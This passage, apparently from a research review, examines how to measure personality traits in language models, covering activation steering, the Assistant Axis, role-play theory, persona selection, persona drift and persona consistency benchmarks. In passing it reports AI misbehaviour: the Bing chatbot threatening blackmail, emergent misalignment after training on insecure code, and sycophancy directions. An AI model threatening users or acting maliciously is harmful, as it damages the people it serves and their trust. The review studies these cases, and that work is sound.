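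In the same study, steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in every game, according to an LLM judge, but made its choices less forgiving in several of them. In one game, the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously betrayed it. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a small amount. A researcher who looked only at the judge's ratings would have concluded that the forgiveness direction worked.

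*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) tested whether characters with similar activations also make similar choices. It compared each of about 2,000 characters with one that had behaved very similarly in written situations and one that had behaved very differently. On the multiple-choice questions, straight-line distance between activations identified the more similar character 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A measure that followed the curved shape of the data reached 64 to 65 per cent. These comparisons were meant to be clear-cut, so distances between activations seem to be only a rough guide to behaviour.

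### Does the direction beat a control, and does the model use it?

Older research on probing classifiers suggests two further tests, the first of which is a control. Any two groups of answers have slightly different average activations, so subtracting one average from the other always produces some direction, even if the groups have nothing to do with a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked its steering effects against random and shuffled controls, much as Hewitt and Liang had used random labels in their control tasks. If a random direction brought out the trait as strongly as the extracted one, steering would be no evidence that the extracted direction had captured the trait.

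Even a direction that outperforms its controls may not reflect the model's own character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from OLMo 3 7B at different points in its training. Some appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, long before any training as an assistant, and still worked on the finished chatbot. A direction for sycophancy therefore shows that a model can represent sycophantic text. To show that an assistant is sycophantic, researchers would have to find that its activations usually lie towards the sycophantic end of that direction and that it behaves sycophantically.

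The second test is whether the model uses the direction, which steering can help to show. Frising and Balcells found directions that cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, but had little influence on open-ended answers when used for steering. This resembles the earlier finding that networks carry information about tense that they don't need. It could also reflect weak steering, since Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt.

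Even successful steering leaves some doubt, because a large addition to the activations can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. At extreme settings, Sun and Zhang's model became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Trying to remove a tendency is a useful further check. In the same experiments, moderate steering away from altruism made the model only slightly more selfish, and stronger steering made it more generous in two games, so altruism and selfishness may not lie in opposite directions inside the model.

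The evidence that the model uses the direction is stronger for the Assistant Axis. When Lu and colleagues kept activations along the axis within a range the model normally reaches, harmful replies became less common. This shows that the axis influences those replies, but not that it contains everything that makes the assistant behave well.

### Access to the weights

All these methods require access to a model's activations, and usually to its weights (the parameters that determine what it computes). A company can use these methods on its own models, but outside researchers mostly have to use open-weight ones. Lu and colleagues did not test any frontier models or any models trained to reason at length before answering.

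Models are difficult to compare even with access to their activations. Each network has its own activations, so a projection of 4.8 in one model can't be compared with the same value in another. Ma and colleagues' scores from 0 to 100 provide a common scale, but they depend on prompts and a judge. A developer can more easily compare a model with its own earlier behaviour, for example to detect when it moves away from its usual position during a conversation.

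## Do the traits belong to the model, the character or the conversation?

Suppose an operator instructs a chatbot to act as a gruff mechanic, and it then scores low on agreeableness. The score might describe the model's weights, which stay the same in every conversation. It might describe the weights combined with this system prompt, or the mechanic persona, which other models could also play. Or it might describe only this session, in which the user was rude from the start. Each possibility leads to a different prediction about the score after the operator changes the prompt or a new user arrives.

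### A game of twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a dialogue agent plays roles. The prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as such a character probably would. The conversation then adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can lead the agent to play a character its developers never intended. In February 2023, for instance, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues think a base model can produce many characters, some of them nasty, and that none is its authentic self, so they don't think such outbursts expose a hidden personality.

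They also argue that the agent doesn't settle on one character in advance, and compare this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object before the other player starts asking yes-or-no questions to identify it. A chatbot can play without choosing one, because each answer only has to fit the earlier answers. Suppose it has said that the object isn't alive, fits in one hand and belongs in a kitchen. A spoon, a cup and a corkscrew are all still possible. If the user gives up, the model might name the spoon, but if the user regenerates that reply, it might name the cup. This couldn't happen if the model had chosen the spoon at the start.

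A personality interview could work the same way. A chatbot asked whether it enjoys parties might say yes in 60 per cent of sessions and no in the other 40 per cent. Its later answers about crowds and small talk would probably match its first answer, because the model is continuing the words of a sociable or a shy character. Each transcript would be coherent, but two fresh sessions would produce the same kind of character only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A researcher who treated each session as a respondent would find a high Cronbach's alpha, because the answers to different items would be correlated across sessions.

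To find out whether the character was settled before the interview, the researcher has to regenerate the first answer or start new sessions. If in 98 per cent of these repeats the chatbot said it enjoyed parties, the model would reliably give sociable answers under that prompt, even if it was only playing a part.

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing base models, and post-training may greatly narrow the range of characters. They point out that an agent could record its object in hidden notes, which would fix the object for the rest of the game. A system prompt or a memory file can similarly fix a character. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) adds that tools and lasting memory narrow the gap between playing a role and the real thing, since an agent playing a helpful secretary can send a real email.

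### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits without reference to what happens inside the model. They start with a measure m, a rule that turns a set of contexts and responses into a score:

s = m((c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)).

Each c is the text the model receives, and each r is its response. A trait is a particular score s. A model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation,

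E[(m − s)²],

is small over repeated samples of contexts and responses. A character is a list of such scores, one for each measure.

For example, suppose a model's score is the percentage of 100 tasks in which it checks before deleting a file. If its scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared deviation from 80 is 16. If half the samples score 60 and half score 100, the average is still 80 but the mean squared deviation is 400, so 80 describes the model badly.

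The result depends on which contexts the researcher samples. A model could be consistently careful with office documents but erratic with databases. Ward and colleagues' definition also covers tendencies that all models share, which Zhao and colleagues' definition excludes.

One of the experiments tested whether models consistently aim to help. For example, a model might suggest a painkiller for a headache. If the researchers then add that the user has already taken one, a model that aims to help should switch to another useful suggestion. Post-trained models scored higher than base models and were more consistent. Part of that consistency follows from the higher scores, because each case counts as a success or a failure, and such scores vary less as the success rate nears 100 per cent. Over 100 cases, the score of a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a standard deviation of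 about 4.9 points, compared with 2.2 for one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

Ward and colleagues also define two properties a trait can have during a conversation. A trait is stationary if the distribution of scores stays the same throughout the conversation. It is reflective if the expected score equals the score of the model's earlier behaviour. If a model's truthfulness is reflective and 30 per cent of its earlier answers were true, about 30 per cent of its next answers will be true.

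Ward and colleagues tested this by starting conversations with ready-made answers, presented as the model's own, and scoring the answers that followed. After ten such exchanges, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers hardly depended on how harmful the earlier ones were, while davinci, an older model, tended to mirror them. Ten untruthful exchanges made GPT-4 less consistently truthful but barely changed its average truthfulness. After longer runs of untruthful answers, GPT-4's truthfulness began to mirror that of the earlier answers, while the other models' did not. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. If so, a more capable model isn't necessarily more stable, and a short test can miss the instability.

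### A default character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree that a language model can play many characters. But they argue that post-training selects and refines a default character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. If they are right, a researcher who gives a chatbot a questionnaire without assigning it a role is studying the Assistant, not a character drawn at random.

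Much of the evidence from Marks and colleagues concerns how the effects of training spread. For example, training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. They attribute the difference to the character that the examples imply. Someone who secretly adds vulnerabilities to code may well be malicious, while someone who writes them on request is only following instructions.

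In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German. Its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so, so the description was enough to change how the model played the character.

Researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The Assistant Axis already exists in base models. Post-training therefore seems to draw on characters the model learned from its original training text.

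Some behaviour is harder to attribute to a character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to portray an assistant with conflicting habits. This is possible, but few observations could count against their view if human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

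A default character may also have traits that appear only in some situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who trains a model to admit its coding mistakes therefore can't assume that it will also admit mistakes in medical advice. Lindsey is also one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model, according to which training in one situation can change the whole character. The two claims are compatible if some examples reveal more about character than others. For instance, hiding vulnerabilities in code suggests malice, whereas almost any character could give a polite answer.

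### What conversation does to a character

Older dialogue models sometimes spoke as the wrong character. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, in a fantasy role-playing game. In one conversation, the model was playing a kitchen helper. When the other character, a hunter, asked for money, the model replied that it was "just a poor hunter". Human raters found such mistakes in 6.5 per cent of the model's utterances and 35 per cent of its conversations. People playing the same game made them in 1.3 per cent of utterances.

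When Shuster and colleagues extended BlenderBot's context from the last 128 tokens to 1,024, enough for the whole conversation, the rate of mistakes rose slightly, to 7.4 per cent of utterances. The loss of the character description, which eventually dropped out of the shorter context, therefore does not seem to explain the mistakes. Their best methods reduced the mistakes by nearly 65 per cent.

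Later models can also change more subtly after a conversation unrelated to the trait. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models chat briefly about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, then gave them a 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as tradition and benevolence. They asked each item in a separate copy of the conversation.

When no character was assigned, the post-trained version of Mixtral was the most stable model. Its rankings of the ten values correlated at .84 on average between topics. Every post-trained model was more stable than its base version. For example, post-training raised the largest Llama 2 model's correlation from .17 to .47. This supports the idea that post-training makes a default character steadier, though a correlation of .47 means the ranking still changed considerably with the topic.

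Kovač and colleagues also had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, and ranked the characters on each value. In a stable ranking, if Gandalf scores higher than another character on benevolence after a joke, he should still score higher after a history question. Mixtral's average correlation was again the highest of any model, but it was only .43, and stability fell as conversations grew longer. The .43 isn't directly comparable with the earlier .84, which concerns the order of values rather than the order of characters.

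The characters that faded in *Stable Personas* had high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Playing these characters, seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, described a typical workday to a neutral partner over 18 turns. The models completed a self-report questionnaire, and three LLM judges used its observer version to rate the conversation. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 36.

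| Assigned symptoms | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No character | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The gap between the observers' ratings of the high-symptom character and of no character shrank by about a quarter. The models may have gradually returned to the default assistant, but the researchers also suggest that later topics may have offered fewer chances to show symptoms, or that the observers may have rated longer texts differently. The observers read the whole conversation so far, so the change in the later turns alone may have been larger than the table shows. Their ratings of the high-symptom character fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude.

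The last row gives a reason to be cautious about self-reports from the default character. Without a role, the models reported almost as many symptoms as the moderate character did, but observers saw hardly any. Scores near the middle of the scale could come from a tendency to choose middling answers.

In a separate experiment with one narrative per conversation, the assigned character accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in self-reports and the choice of model for 0.3 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose very different characters, which makes the first figure large. Even so, a reader could infer a lot about the instructions from one of these scores, but almost nothing about which model had received them.

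### Described events and different software

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, first under neutral conditions and then with a described situation. The situations were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Scores varied little over five neutral trials, but some changed sharply when the prompt described an event. Describing a divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism score by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60.

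The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that divorce lowered Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness by more than 12 points each, but in their summary of average effects, divorce affects Claude the least of all six events. Their claim that models overreact compared with humans relies on the same summary, so it is also doubtful.

It is also unclear whose personality changed. A chatbot can't get divorced, so the prompt effectively asks it to answer as someone who has. A rise in neuroticism may show that the model has learned how divorced people tend to feel, but it doesn't show that the assistant itself would become more anxious after a user mentioned a divorce. Testing that would require a conversation in which the user talks about their own divorce.

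AutoGen, one of the two agent frameworks, allows a more useful comparison because it ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was also tested on its own. In several of the described places, AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points, whereas GPT-4o-mini's typically fell by about 2. The weights were the same, so apart from random variation, the difference must have come from AutoGen's software and instructions. GPT-4o-mini's score alone would have been a poor guide to the agent built on it.

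### Cross-examining a persona

A persona can seem coherent because nobody has asked it enough questions. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PICON*, using a method modelled on police interrogation. Their system asked each persona ten questions about basic facts such as age and occupation, then 40 that each built on earlier answers. It checked factual claims against the web, then repeated the first ten questions. The researchers tested ten personas from each of eight systems, as well as 63 people who answered as themselves.

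Follow-up questions revealed contradictions that no two answers alone would have shown. One persona gave its spouse's full name, said that this person had died in 2004, and later said that the marriage took place in 2018. But several systems contradicted themselves less often than people did. Twin 2K 500, a system based on real people's survey answers, avoided contradiction in 98 per cent of its answers, compared with 94 per cent for people. This was partly because it gave a substantive answer to only 38 per cent of the questions, compared with 86 per cent for people. Kim and colleagues therefore combined the two rates into one score, on which people reached .90 and the best system .81.

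The researchers also repeated the basic questions in new sessions, a test close to the one that the game of twenty questions calls for. The share of matching answers ranged from 92 per cent for DeepPersona, which uses long written profiles, to 31 per cent for Consistent LLM, a model trained to keep a persona consistent. When the researchers shuffled the questions and had Consistent LLM always choose the most likely token, its figure fell to 15 per cent, so random sampling can't be the main cause of the mismatches. Some of these systems seem to make up basic facts during the conversation, much as a chatbot makes up the object in the game.

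Kim and colleagues left personality and values out of the test because an outgoing person can also like staying at home without contradiction. How consistently a persona gives its birth year may not show how stable its temperament is.

### Which unit a probe can describe

The table shows what each kind of probe can describe on its own and what researchers would have to vary to support a broader claim.

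| Probe | What the result describes | What to vary next |
|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire or interview | That session | Fresh sessions |
| A questionnaire repeated in fresh sessions | The model with that system prompt, at the start of a conversation | System prompts and earlier conversation |
| A questionnaire with an assigned character | The persona as this model describes it | Other models, and observers' ratings |
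| A chained interview with retests | How well the persona holds together in that session | Fresh sessions |
| Logs of an agent's work | The model with its harness and settings | Harnesses and types of task |
| An activation reading | The model's state at one point in a session | Prompts, characters and length of conversation |

No single test result describes the weights alone, because a model always answers in some context. Researchers can still learn about the weights by giving several models the same wide range of system prompts, characters and conversations. If one model checks before deleting files when it plays a tutor, a mechanic or no character at all, and still does so after a long argument with a user, the tendency probably comes from its weights. If it checks only when it plays the tutor, the tendency depends more on the prompt.

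Models can also differ in how easily context changes their behaviour. *Stable Personas* gave GPT 5.1 and Claude the same high-symptom character, but it faded much more in GPT 5.1. How long a model keeps up an assigned character could itself be a trait of the model, even though the character came from the prompt.

Buyers usually need to know how a model behaves in their own setup. A hospital, for example, will use a model with its own system prompt, software and patient records, often in long sessions. A low recklessness score from a default chatbot in a new session applies to a different system, so the hospital should test its complete system, including in conversations as long as those its staff will have.
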